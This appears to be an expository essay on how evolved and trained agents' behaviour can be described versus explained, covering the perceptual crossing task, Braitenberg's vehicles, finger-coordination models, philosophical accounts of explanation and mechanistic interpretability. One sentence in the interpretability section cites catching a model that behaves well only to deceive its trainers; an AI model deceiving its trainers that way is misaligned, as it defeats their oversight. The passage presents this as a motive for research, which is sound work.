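# Describing versus Explaining the Behaviour of Evolved and Learned Agents

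## Agents, behaviour and mechanism

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents have controllers produced by an automatic search or a training algorithm rather than written by a person. Researchers can record everything such an agent does, under any number of conditions, and still not know what produces the behaviour. Describing behaviour and explaining it are separate tasks that require different evidence. They differ most for coordination, a lasting relation between the behaviours of two or more agents, because its cause need not lie in any single agent.

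In one simulation, two agents move around a ring. Each has one touch sensor and can only move left or right. From almost any pair of starting positions, they find each other and stay together, leaving the other objects on the ring alone even though every object feels the same. This description does not settle the cause, which could lie in the network that controls each agent, in some cue from the objects, or in how each agent's movements change what the other senses.

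### The perceptual crossing task

The case comes from an experiment with people that Auvray, Lenay and Stewart introduced in *Perceptual Interactions in a Minimalist Virtual Environment* (2009). Two participants moved cursors along an invisible line and felt a signal on contact. Researchers have since run the experiment many times with simulated agents.

In the standard version the ring measures 600 units around. Each agent has a sensor 4 units wide, which gives 1 while it overlaps an object and 0 otherwise. The agents face each other across the line, so two identical controllers carry them in opposite directions. An agent can meet three things, all 4 units wide:

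| Object | How it moves | Agent's sensor on contact | Partner's sensor on contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed object | Never | On | Unaffected |
| Partner's shadow | Copies the partner's movement, 48 units away from it | On | Unaffected |
| Partner | Under its own control | On | On |

Each agent has its own fixed object, which the partner cannot sense. The objects sit on opposite sides of the ring, at 148 to 152 units and at 448 to 452. The shadow has no sensor, so only the agent touching it senses the contact. Lerique (2022), in *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, compares touching the partner to meeting someone's eyes, and touching the shadow to looking at someone who is looking away.

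The details vary between studies, and numbers from one version do not apply to another. The human experiment in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* places the shadow 150 units away. *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, by Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, uses objects about 2 units wide and a sensor whose signal rises smoothly as an object comes near. It also omits the delay between sensor and network that earlier simulations relied on, which was 25 time units in one of them.

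### How an agent is evolved or trained

An evolved agent is a simulated body whose controller came out of repeated selection and mutation. Merritt and colleagues keep a population of 96 candidates, each a list of numbers that specifies one controller. To test a candidate, they put the same controller into both agents and run the pair from 78 combinations of starting positions, for 800 time units each. The first 400 units do not count, which gives the agents time to meet. The score for a run, its fitness, is

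$$f = 1 - \frac{\bar{d} - 2}{298}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the agents over the second half. A pair that stays within touching distance scores 1, and a pair that stays on opposite sides of the ring, 300 units apart, scores 0. Two agents that circle past each other for ever spend equal time at every distance. Their average is 150, so they score about 0.5, and that figure is the mark of failure rather than zero.

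The algorithm then makes a child from each selected parent by adding small random changes to the parent's numbers, and half the time it also mixes in numbers from another candidate. A child replaces its parent if it scores at least as well. The algorithm repeats this for 1,000 generations. Of 100 such runs with three-neuron controllers, only 12 ended with a fitness above 0.99.

The experimenters choose the body, the size of the network and the score, but evolution sets the network's parameters, and the score does not specify how an agent should achieve it. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, evolved agents to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. His score counted only the horizontal distance between agent and object when the object came level with the agent. The best agent centred each object in its field of view and then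 moved back and forth beneath it, a scanning strategy that was not part of the score. Selection also keeps solutions that depend on accidents of the set-up. In preliminary work, Merritt and colleagues found that most agents evolved in a simulation with coarse time steps failed when the computer calculated the same movements in finer ones.

A learned agent gets its network from training. The usual method starts with arbitrary connection strengths, or weights, works out which small change to each weight would improve some objective, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. In reinforcement learning the objective is reward, a number the agent receives as it acts. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, trained pairs of agents this way on a version of the perceptual crossing task. At each of 100 steps, an agent received its own position, its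 last action, its last reward and whether the previous step had brought a contact. It then moved left, moved right or stayed put. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and limits how much a single update can change the network.

The fitness of an evolved pair depends on the distance between the agents, which neither agent can sense. Fernando and colleagues object that such a score presupposes an "oracle" that already knows which object is the partner. They instead rewarded agents for things an agent could work out from its own record, such as repeating a pattern of contacts it had just received. Rewards for imitation and rewards for mutual influence both led to agents that spent more time with each other than with shadows or fixed objects. Researchers therefore cannot infer a network's reward from its behaviour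 alone, or how it works from its reward alone.

Nobody designs the mechanism in either procedure, and nobody knows it when the run ends. The mechanism is the parts of the system, what they do and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. The same problem arose with the Homeostat, a device built in 1948 by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that changed its own internal settings until it reached a stable state. According to LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, his colleague William Grey Walter remarked that although the machine was man-made, an experimenter could not tell what its circuit was at a given moment without taking it apart. Simulated agents remove that obstacle, because anyone can print out every number in the network at every moment, but someone must still work out from those numbers how the network produces the behaviour.

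### The network inside an evolved agent

Most evolved agents of this kind run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a small network with feedback connections whose states change continuously. Merritt and colleagues give the equation for each neuron $i$ in a network of $N$ neurons as

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + g_i s + I_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the state of neuron $i$ and $dy_i/dt$ is the rate at which it changes. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$; a positive weight excites and a negative one inhibits. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the level at which neuron $j$ becomes active. The output of neuron $j$ is $o_j = \sigma(y_j + \theta_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The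 sensor reading is $s$, the weight $g_i$ sets how strongly it acts on neuron $i$, and $I_i$ is any other outside input.

If everything after $-y_i$ added up to a constant, the state would drift towards that constant, covering about 63 per cent of the remaining distance in every $\tau_i$ units of time. A neuron with a time constant of 10 therefore takes ten times as long to respond as one with a time constant of 1. In the working network the sum is never constant for long, because it includes the outputs of the other neurons, which depend in turn on neuron $i$. The effect of a touch therefore depends on the network's state when the touch arrives, and that state carries traces of earlier touches, so no separate memory store is necessary.

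Two of the neurons drive the motors. In Merritt and colleagues' model, the agent's velocity is $v = 2(o_1 - o_2)$, so it moves one way when the first neuron is more active and the other way when the second is. Eighteen numbers completely specify a three-neuron controller: nine weights between neurons, three weights from the sensor, three biases and three time constants.

### Closed and open loops

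The equation treats $s$ as an external input, but on the ring the agent's own actions partly determine $s$. The network sets the velocity, the velocity changes the position, the position determines what the sensor overlaps, and the sensor acts on the network, forming a closed loop. Beer therefore treats the nervous system, body and environment as one coupled system whose parts affect one another over time, and he argues that the behaviour cannot properly be attributed to any single part.

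An agent's sensory input depends partly on its own movement. A sensor 4 units wide touches an object 4 units wide over 8 units of relative travel. An agent that crosses its fixed object at a speed of 1 unit per time unit therefore receives a touch lasting 8 time units, and at half that speed the touch lasts 16. If the agent and its partner move towards each other, both at speed 1, the touch lasts only 4. A touch from the partner's shadow also lasts 4, since the shadow moves exactly as the partner does, so the signal from a first pass is the same in both cases. What happens next may differ, because the partner's network also receives a touch when the agents meet and its movement may change as a result, whereas a partner whose shadow has just passed by carries on as before.

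This complicates any inference from a recording. Suppose agents tend to move away after long contacts. The long contacts may cause the departures, but a contact is long partly because the state of the agent's network made it move slowly, and that same state could also make it leave.

In an open loop, the experimenter fixes the input regardless of what the agent does, for example as a touch lasting exactly 10 time units. This removes the ambiguity but may put the network into states it never enters on the ring. Merritt and colleagues use an intermediate case, replacing the partner with a decoy that swings back and forth at a set rate and cannot respond. This opens the loop through the partner, but the agent's own movements still determine when it touches the decoy.

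### Score, response rule and mechanism

People who study such a pair make three sorts of statement about it, and each answers its own question.

A fitness score of 0.99 measures how well a pair of agents does the task, but it does not even describe what they do. When Merritt and colleagues retested their evolved controllers more strictly, 26 still scored above 0.99. Some of these pairs kept crossing each other indefinitely, while others crossed a few times and then stopped side by side.

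"An agent leaves after a long contact" is a response rule, a description of what the agent does under particular conditions. Such a rule supports predictions that a score does not. If this one holds, making the fixed object wider should make the agent more likely to leave. Establishing the rule requires careful observation but no examination of the network.

An account of the mechanism explains how the behaviour comes about. For these agents, it would have to specify which neurons change, how fast and under what influence, and how those changes move the agent. If the partner's movements help to produce the behaviour, the account should include them too. It should also allow us to predict what happens when the parts change, such as when one connection is removed or one time constant doubles.

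It is easy to go from a rule to a mechanism without noticing, because the two can sound like the same finding. If the rule is "the agent leaves after a long contact", then "the agent has a timer that measures contacts" is a further claim about a part inside the network, and the observations behind the rule are not a test of it.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg illustrated this difficulty in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple machines on wheels. According to teaching notes from the University of Sussex, Vehicle 2a has two light sensors at the front, and each speeds up the motor on its own side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. In Vehicle 2b the wires cross, so it swings towards the lamp and hits it at speed. Braitenberg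 remarks that onlookers will call the first a coward and the second aggressive. In Vehicles 3a and 3b, light slows the motors instead. With straight wires (3a) the vehicle comes to rest facing the lamp, and with crossed wires (3b) it comes to rest facing away.

Each of these predictions takes a few seconds for someone who knows the wiring. Inferring the wiring from behaviour is harder. A machine that turns away from a lamp could be 2a, with straight wires that excite, or 3b, with crossed wires that inhibit. An observer can distinguish them by speed, since 2a accelerates near the light and 3b slows down. But an engineer could rebuild 2a so that each sensor inhibits a relay that would otherwise hold back the motor. Properly adjusted, the new machine would move exactly as the old one did, and an observer could not tell them apart. In a passage that Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) reproduces,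 Braitenberg concludes that nobody can determine the hidden mechanism for certain without opening the box, because "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". He adds that people who try tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

Knowing an agent's internal mechanism is not enough to explain its behaviour. The Sussex notes point out that when the link between sensor and motor is not simply proportional, running a vehicle may be the only way to find out what it will do. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) describes a book by Jeff Yoshimi and Scott Hotton that spends 250 pages on the mathematics of the paths these machines can take. According to course notes in Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, engineers may have the full program or wiring diagram and still find it hard to explain how it leads to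 the behaviour they observe. Similarly, someone who has just evolved a three-neuron agent knows its eighteen numbers and can run the simulation as often as they like, but may still struggle to explain what the agent does.

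## Deciding what would count as an explanation

Anyone who wants to explain an agent whose every parameter is known has to decide what is still missing. Some scientists and philosophers accept an equation that predicts the behaviour as an explanation, while others insist on an account of the parts that produce it. The choice determines what evidence to collect and when to stop. The coordination of a person's two index fingers, which has been studied thoroughly, shows how far apart these standards are.

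### Two moving fingers

Someone who moves both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome can comfortably keep up either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers point inwards together and then outwards together. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If the person starts in anti-phase and the metronome speeds up, the fingers tend to slip into the in-phase pattern without the person deciding to change. They do not slip the other way, and slowing the metronome does not bring back the anti-phase pattern.

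In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) raised the metronome rate from 1 to 3 cycles per second in steps of 0.25 and told participants to let the pattern change if it began to. Of the eight people whose data they analysed, five switched from anti-phase to in-phase, at rates between 1.5 and 2.25 cycles per second, and three never switched.

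Hermann Haken, J. A. Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published the standard model of this behaviour in 1985. In its usual form it is a single equation:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the relative phase, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers are in phase and $\pi$ (180 degrees) when they are in anti-phase. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of two influences on $\phi$. The $a$ term always pushes the fingers towards the in-phase pattern, and the $b$ term pushes them towards whichever of the two patterns is nearer. The ratio $b/a$ is high when the fingers move slowly and falls as they speed up.

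Both sine terms are zero at $\phi = 0$ and at $\phi = \pi$, so the equation allows either pattern to continue for ever if nothing disturbs it. To find out whether anti-phase survives a disturbance, set $\phi = \pi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Then $\sin\phi \approx -\varepsilon$ and $\sin 2\phi \approx 2\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\varepsilon$$

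The disturbance dies away if $4b$ is greater than $a$ and grows if it is smaller, so anti-phase movement becomes unstable when $b/a$ falls below 1/4. The same calculation around $\phi = 0$ gives $-(a + 4b)\,\varepsilon$, so the disturbance always shrinks and the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. The fingers therefore switch only from anti-phase to in-phase, and they stay in phase when the metronome slows down.

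The equation also predicts that the anti-phase pattern becomes less stable as the switch approaches. Because $\sin 2\phi = 2\sin\phi\cos\phi$, the equation has another resting point wherever $\cos\phi = -a/4b$, and this point is the boundary between the two patterns. A nudge has to shift anti-phase fingers by about 76 degrees to push them across it when $b/a$ is 1, but only by about 34 degrees when $b/a$ is 0.3. If $a$ stays the same, the fingers also take fifteen times as long to recover from a small nudge at 0.3 as at 1. *Multistability and metastability* (Kelso, 2012) reports that experiments have confirmed both the slower recovery and the larger fluctuations that go with it, including in recordings of brain activity.

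The model predicts that a gradual change will lead to a sudden one, with a threshold, a direction and warning signs. It does not include any muscle, nerve or brain region.

### Explanation by law

The finger model already counts as an explanation by one long-standing standard, the covering-law account. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that a phenomenon is explained when a description of it follows logically from general laws and a statement of the starting conditions. Newton's explanation of the planets' motion is the usual example. In the finger model, anyone can deduce which pattern the fingers will settle into from a starting phase and a value of $b/a$. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argued that some models of this type fit the covering-law account better than a mechanistic one. Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in Dynamical Cognitive Science*,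 argued that the researchers who build such models are looking for laws.

Laws are attractive because they can cover many different phenomena. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, point out that versions of the finger equation also describe speech, handedness and how two people coordinate their movements, and regard this as a textbook case of scientific unification. Kelso's list also includes a rider on a horse and a person moving with a computer-generated partner.

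The same equation holds for a person's two fingers and for two people who fall into step. The two people share no nerves, so the nerves that connect a person's hands cannot be what all these cases have in common. The equation therefore cannot identify the cause in a particular case, such as what links the fingers.

Critics call such models mere descriptions. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, traces this criticism to $\phi$ and $b/a$ referring only to observable features of the movement. He quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's view that an explanation should show why a relation holds, and so reveal when it might fail. In Dechaux and colleagues' study, the equation can accommodate the three people who never switched if their $b/a$ stayed above 1/4, but it doesn't explain why the ratio would have stayed there. When the researchers told the five switchers to hold on to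 the anti-phase pattern, three held it to the end and the other two switched later than before. The researchers had to modify the model to allow for this, because nobody could have predicted from the original equation alone that an instruction would shift the threshold.

The rule that an agent on the ring leaves after a long contact has the same weakness. Zednik notes that cognitive scientists usually treat such regularities as things to explain.

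### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed a different standard in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires answers at three levels. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr tried to connect a step in detecting edges to particular cells in the visual cortex.

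The case for separating the levels is that different machines can run the same procedure. *Marr's Three Levels* gives the example of a Lisp program, which is a perfectly good analysis of what a computer is doing even though it doesn't specify how the machine stores lists or finds the first item in one.

The same freedom is the main difficulty, because a procedure that yields the right outputs may not be the one the system uses. To keep the two fingers in time, a single clock in the brain might send timed commands to both hands, or each hand might keep its own rhythm and correct itself towards the other. Either procedure could work, so Zednik insists that investigators show that the system carries out the operations they propose.

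Marr's scheme is also a poor fit for the switch, the behaviour that makes the fingers interesting. The top level describes a task and why a given computation accomplishes it, whereas the switch is a breakdown of the pattern the person set out to produce. The agents on the ring pose a related problem. The fitness score measures the distance between them, but neither agent can sense that distance, so it is doubtful that each computes how to minimise it.

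### Parts and activities

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the best-known account of mechanistic explanation in 2000. On their account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. William Bechtel and his colleagues developed a similar account and described how scientists reach such explanations. Scientists break the behaviour into simpler operations and the system into parts, and try to match the operations to the parts.

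The daily clock of the fruit fly is a favourite example. In Stepp and colleagues' summary, the fly's cells copy a gene called *per* into messenger RNA and use the RNA to make a protein, which enters the nucleus and blocks further copying of the gene. As the protein breaks down, copying resumes and the cycle begins again. Mutations in *per* alter the fly's rhythm, as we would expect if the gene is a working part of the clock. A purely mathematical description of the rhythm would not have indicated where to look for such mutations.

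The finger equation fails by this standard. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, a critique of the mechanists, Franklin-Hall (2016) reports that they most readily reject models consisting of a single principle that relates a system's inputs to its outputs. Such a model treats the system as a black box.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the objection into a formal requirement and applied it to the finger model. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between variables to causal relations between parts. Relative phase is a relation between two movements, so it does not correspond to any part that produces them. On this view, people who find the model explanatory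 have mistaken a compact summary of the behaviour for its cause.

The requirement is looser than it sounds. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes Kaplan as saying in another work that a model needs only at least one variable that corresponds to an identifiable part, and at least one causal dependency. Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model that meets the requirement explains better as it gains relevant detail.

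Ross objects that detail can get in the way of an explanation. Neurons with different sets of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, may fire in qualitatively the same way. A two-variable model captures this shared pattern, with one variable for whatever raises the voltage and one for whatever lowers it again. To explain why these neurons behave alike, a neuroscientist has to show that the differences between their channels do not matter. Listing more channels would not help. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, describe a parallel case from physics. Simulations with far fewer particles than a real fluid reproduce its flow because they share a few essential features with it, such as the conservation of what flows.

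Someone with 26 successful controllers for the ring faces a similar choice. They might explain every pair separately by drawing a wiring diagram of each controller, but still miss what the pairs that keep crossing each other have in common.

### Dynamical explanation

Advocates of dynamical explanation deny that an account of behaviour has to begin with separate parts. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued this in 1995 using the governor on James Watt's steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. Arm angle and engine speed influence each other at every moment, so van Gelder saw no sequence of steps in the regulation and no internal symbols that would help explain it. He argued that it is better to write equations for how the quantities change together and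 study the states they settle into. This method suits a closed loop such as the one on the ring, in which neither agent's movement comes first.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended such models as explanations in their own right. They argued that it is enough for a model to describe what happens and predict what would have happened in different circumstances. Ross is sympathetic to their conclusion but thinks that appealing again to predictive success leaves them open to Kaplan and Craver's objection that predicting is not explaining.

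Kaplan and Craver also argued that Kelso had come to see the importance of mechanisms, because after developing the finger model he and his colleagues went on to model the brain activity behind the movements. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, named this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument" and rejected it. The later model treats the cortex as a continuous sheet with three special regions: one that responds to the metronome, one that responds to the finger's movement and one that drives the finger. Lamb and Chemero replied that its equations are as dynamical as those of the earlier model, and that the regions affect one another so strongly that nobody can define what one does independently of the rest.

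The two sides disagree partly about what "mechanistic" means. Lamb and Chemero reserve the word for models of discrete parts that interact in a mostly linear way. Kaplan's condition has no such restriction, so a model in which a motor region drives a finger seems to meet it however complicated its equations are. Kelso himself wrote in 2012 that laws and mechanisms are complementary and that a comprehensive understanding needs both.

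Zednik argues that differential equations are a language that can describe either a law or a mechanism, depending on what the symbols stand for. He accepts that the finger model expresses a law. His counterexample is Esther Thelen and colleagues' model of a well-known error in infants. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then, in full view, at place B. Infants between about 7 and 12 months old often reach for A anyway. In the model, each location has a level of activation, and the infant reaches for a location when its activation passes a threshold. Three inputs raise the activation: the fixed layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden, and a trace of earlier reaches. Zednik counts these inputs as proposed operations of a mechanism, still sketchy but open to further investigation. The model therefore breaks the behaviour down as mechanists recommend.

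Zednik makes the same case for Beer's circle-catching agent. He takes the mechanism's parts to be the agent, with its body and network, and the environment, and he explains the behaviour by how the two affect each other. If he is right, a mechanism can extend beyond an agent's body, and for two agents on a ring it can include the partner.

The finger model is a borderline case in this respect. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016) note in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action* that the 1985 proposal was a pair of coupled oscillators, and that the familiar equation for $\phi$ is an approximation derived from it. In the full version, each finger's position has its own variable, so the variables correspond to identifiable things. But the term that couples the fingers, which a mechanist would most want explained, still has no counterpart in the body.

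### What would change under intervention

According to Ross's summary of James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation cites factors that would change the outcome if they were changed. This test does not mention parts or laws. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading does not explain the storm.

The test separates causes from mere predictors and applies at any scale, so both sides of the dispute rely on it. Kaplan and Craver use Woodward's theory to define what they mean by a causal mechanism. Meyer (2020), in *The Non-mechanistic Option*, argues that the same theory, applied even-handedly, shows that the finger model is a genuine explanation without any detail about mechanisms. Experimenters can change the speed of the metronome and watch the pattern change as predicted. They can also disturb the brain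 directly, as in an experiment by Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues that Kelso reports. Magnetic pulses to motor areas pushed people from anti-phase into the in-phase pattern but not back, as the model predicts.

An explanation may pass the test and still be shallow. "Turning up the metronome makes the fingers switch" is a true claim about an intervention, but it does not explain how the switch happens. It is also hard to change one thing at a time. An experimenter can set the metronome but cannot directly set $b/a$, which is a quantity in the model, and moving faster affects much else in the body.

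Dechaux and colleagues' instruction to hold on shows that even a simple intervention needs a lot of checking. Participants ran about 7 per cent ahead of the metronome when holding on, compared with 3.5 per cent when letting go, so the instruction changed their speed as well as their intention. This side effect does not undermine the result, because faster movement should have made the switch happen earlier, but it happened later or not at all. The order of the trials is a bigger problem. Everyone did the letting-go trials first, because in preliminary tests people who began by holding on could not then let go. Practice may therefore explain some of the difference, although the researchers gave participants practice beforehand to limit this.

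Woodward's test is perhaps most useful for checking explanations of the other kinds. It can show whether a claimed dependence is real, but investigators must decide how much of the underlying mechanism they need to explain.

### Explaining trained networks

The same dispute has reached machine learning, where the systems are far larger than a three-neuron controller. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of trained networks relate to what the networks do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this research is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers hope to evaluate, predict and control models from what happens inside them. They also hope to catch failures that tests of behaviour could miss, such as a model that behaves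 well only to deceive its trainers. According to the survey, it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for such cases.

Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of a small recurrent network is an early example of what a successful explanation might look like. He trained the network to predict the next word, or type of word, in a sentence and then analysed the activity of its hidden units. According to Zednik, Elman found three operations, which identified whether a noun was singular or plural, whether it was a subject or an object, and whether the verb required, allowed or ruled out a direct object. Each operation was spread over many units, so examining the units one by one would not have revealed it. Zednik accepts this as the description of a mechanism, which means that a part of a mechanism need not be a single component.

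Researchers often introduce mechanistic interpretability by contrasting it with the study of behaviour. They reason, as Braitenberg did, that a model's success at a task cannot show how the model does it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) accepts that premise but argues that the contrast is misleading. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so researchers have nothing definite to explain until the phenomenon has been described carefully. Behaviour is also evidence at later stages. When researchers disable a component to learn what it does, they usually look at how the model's output changes. Unexpected responses in unusual cases, and the way performance breaks down, can favour one proposed algorithm over another.

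This is a good argument against neglecting behaviour, but it does not show that behaviour is sufficient for an explanation, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that it does. Rival algorithms may produce the same behaviour in every case anyone has tried, and formal analysis is needed to establish how far better tests could separate them.

Williams and colleagues also argue against the belief that every network has one correct division into parts. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher's settings determine whether the same model yields fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones. Researchers tend to see this as a defect in the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without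 asking which is the true level, and that a division is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

That is a demanding criterion, because a division is justified only by what people can do with it. But whether a division meets it depends on the purpose. A set of features that is good enough for steering a chatbot's tone might be useless for detecting deception, so anyone who reports an explanation should specify what it is meant to explain.

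Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can mean either something inside the model, such as a direction in its pattern of activity, or something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who says a model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature is therefore claiming both that a certain internal pattern exists and that its function is to represent the bridge. Evidence for the first claim may be far from enough to establish the second, since a pattern that appears whenever the bridge comes up might represent bridges in general or San Francisco.

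Standards for such claims are still developing. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong, and propose a common framework for evaluating them. These requirements apply to every side of the older disagreement, since a law, an algorithm and a list of parts can each be too vague to test.

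For the two agents on the ring, the standards lead to different goals and call for different evidence:

| Standard | What would satisfy it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Covering law | A general rule or equation from which the pair's movements follow | Correct predictions for new starting positions and object sizes |
| Marr's levels | The problem each agent solves, the procedure it uses and the neurons that carry it out | Tests that separate rival procedures, and recordings that tie each step to neurons |
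| Mechanistic | The parts that keep the pair together, what each does and how they are organised, including the partner if it contributes | Recordings from the parts, and the effects of altering or removing them |
| Dynamical | Equations for the coupled agents, and an analysis of the states the pair settles into | Recorded paths, recovery from small disturbances, and switches at predicted points |
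| Interventionist | The variables that make a difference, and how the outcome depends on each | Experiments that change one variable and hold the others fixed |

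## Characterising the behaviour

Whichever standard investigators adopt, they first need an accurate account of what the agent does. A behavioural characterisation is a systematic account based only on observation from outside. Investigators test the agent far beyond the conditions of its evolution or training, map its performance over starting positions, and vary one feature of the stimulus at a time. They also change the stimulus midway through a trial to find out when the response becomes fixed, and vary the agent's history as well as its present input.

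Beer applied most of these steps to his circle-catching agent before he analysed its network, so readers can compare what he found by testing the agent with what he could explain by analysing the network.

### The agent and its score

The agent is a disc 30 units across that moves left and right while an object falls towards it at 3 units per time unit. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units, which measures 42.4 units from corner to corner. The object starts up to 50 units to either side of the agent.

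The agent senses the object through seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. Each ray that meets the object excites its own sensory neuron, more strongly the nearer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's velocity. The left half of the network is a mirror image of the right half.

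Beer ran 14 evolutionary searches with small variations in the procedure. Seven of them averaged above 90 per cent on the task, and he chose the best agent for study. After 80 generations, it scored 99.83 per cent on the search's 24 evaluation trials, which were evenly spaced over the range of starting positions.

### Testing beyond the evaluation trials

On 10,000 trials with random starting positions in the same range, the agent averaged 97.08 per cent. The shortfall from a perfect score is seventeen times as large, although the average still looks excellent. The average does not show whether the agent is slightly inaccurate everywhere or fails badly in a few places, so Beer plotted the score against the starting position.

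The agent's failures were concentrated in a few ranges of starting positions. Very close to the centre line, it did badly with both shapes. It cannot avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because both halves of its network receive the same input and nothing moves it to one side. It also wrongly avoided circles that started in two broader bands. These bands lay between the positions used in the 24 evaluation trials, so selection had never acted against this fault. Circles that started nearest the centre followed a path otherwise typical of circles from the opposite side, and Beer suggests that the bands may mark the transition between two ways of handling a circle.

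He also held objects still at various heights, which never happened during evolution. At 175 units or more, the agent centred itself under either shape. Between 100 and 150 units, it swept back and forth, faster under a diamond than under a circle. At 75 units it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, and at 50 units it did the reverse. The reversal does not affect the score, because in an ordinary trial the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond before the object gets that close. But it rules out the simplest description of the agent, that it recognises circles and approaches them.

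### Varying one feature at a time

To find out where the agent draws the line between the two shapes, Beer made hybrids. If $R(\psi)$ is the distance from an object's centre to its edge in direction $\psi$, the hybrid is

$$R_\alpha(\psi) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{circle}}(\psi) + \alpha\,R_{\text{diamond}}(\psi)$$

so $\alpha = 0$ gives a circle, $\alpha = 1$ gives a diamond, and values in between give a circle with increasingly prominent corners. He ran 1,000 trials at each value of $\alpha$.

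This is a psychophysical test, in which the experimenter varies one feature of a stimulus and records how the response changes. Beer was looking for categorical perception, in which a perceiver sorts a continuous range of stimuli into distinct classes, as people do with speech sounds. The usual evidence is a labelling curve, which shows how the perceiver classifies each stimulus, and a discrimination curve, which shows how well it distinguishes neighbouring ones. The agent's labelling curve fell steeply at about $\alpha = 0.3$ because the agent caught most objects below that value and avoided most above it. Its responses to hybrids 0.1 apart in $\alpha$ also differed most at about 0.3.

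The agent had never encountered a hybrid during evolution, so selection did not set this boundary directly. The second curve adds less evidence than it seems to, because Beer calculated it from differences in catching performance. It is roughly the slope of the first curve, so it has to peak where that curve is steepest. Experiments on people usually measure discrimination with a separate task.

The one odd feature of the labelling curve was a second peak at about $\alpha = 0.85$, where the agent caught many objects that were nearly diamonds. Errors on unfamiliar shapes are unsurprising, but the curve did not show why they clustered there.

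Varying $\alpha$ changes several things at once, including the object's width, its corners and how far it protrudes towards the agent. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the diamond's four corners, three of which the agent can sense as the object falls. To separate these effects, Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing at the agent made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width.

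He then varied the widths of horizontal lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds. The boundary fell at an average width of 33.1 units and the odd peak at 40.3, with little variation between shapes. These values are close to those of the hybrids, whose width is $30 + 12.4\alpha$, or 33.7 at the boundary and 40.6 at the peak. The boundary still shifted slightly with the type of object, so protrusion has a small effect too.

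### Changing the object in mid-fall

Beer switched the object during the fall to find out when the agent commits. If a circle turned into a diamond and the agent still caught it, the agent had already committed to catching. He repeated the test with later and later switches, and with diamonds that turned into circles.

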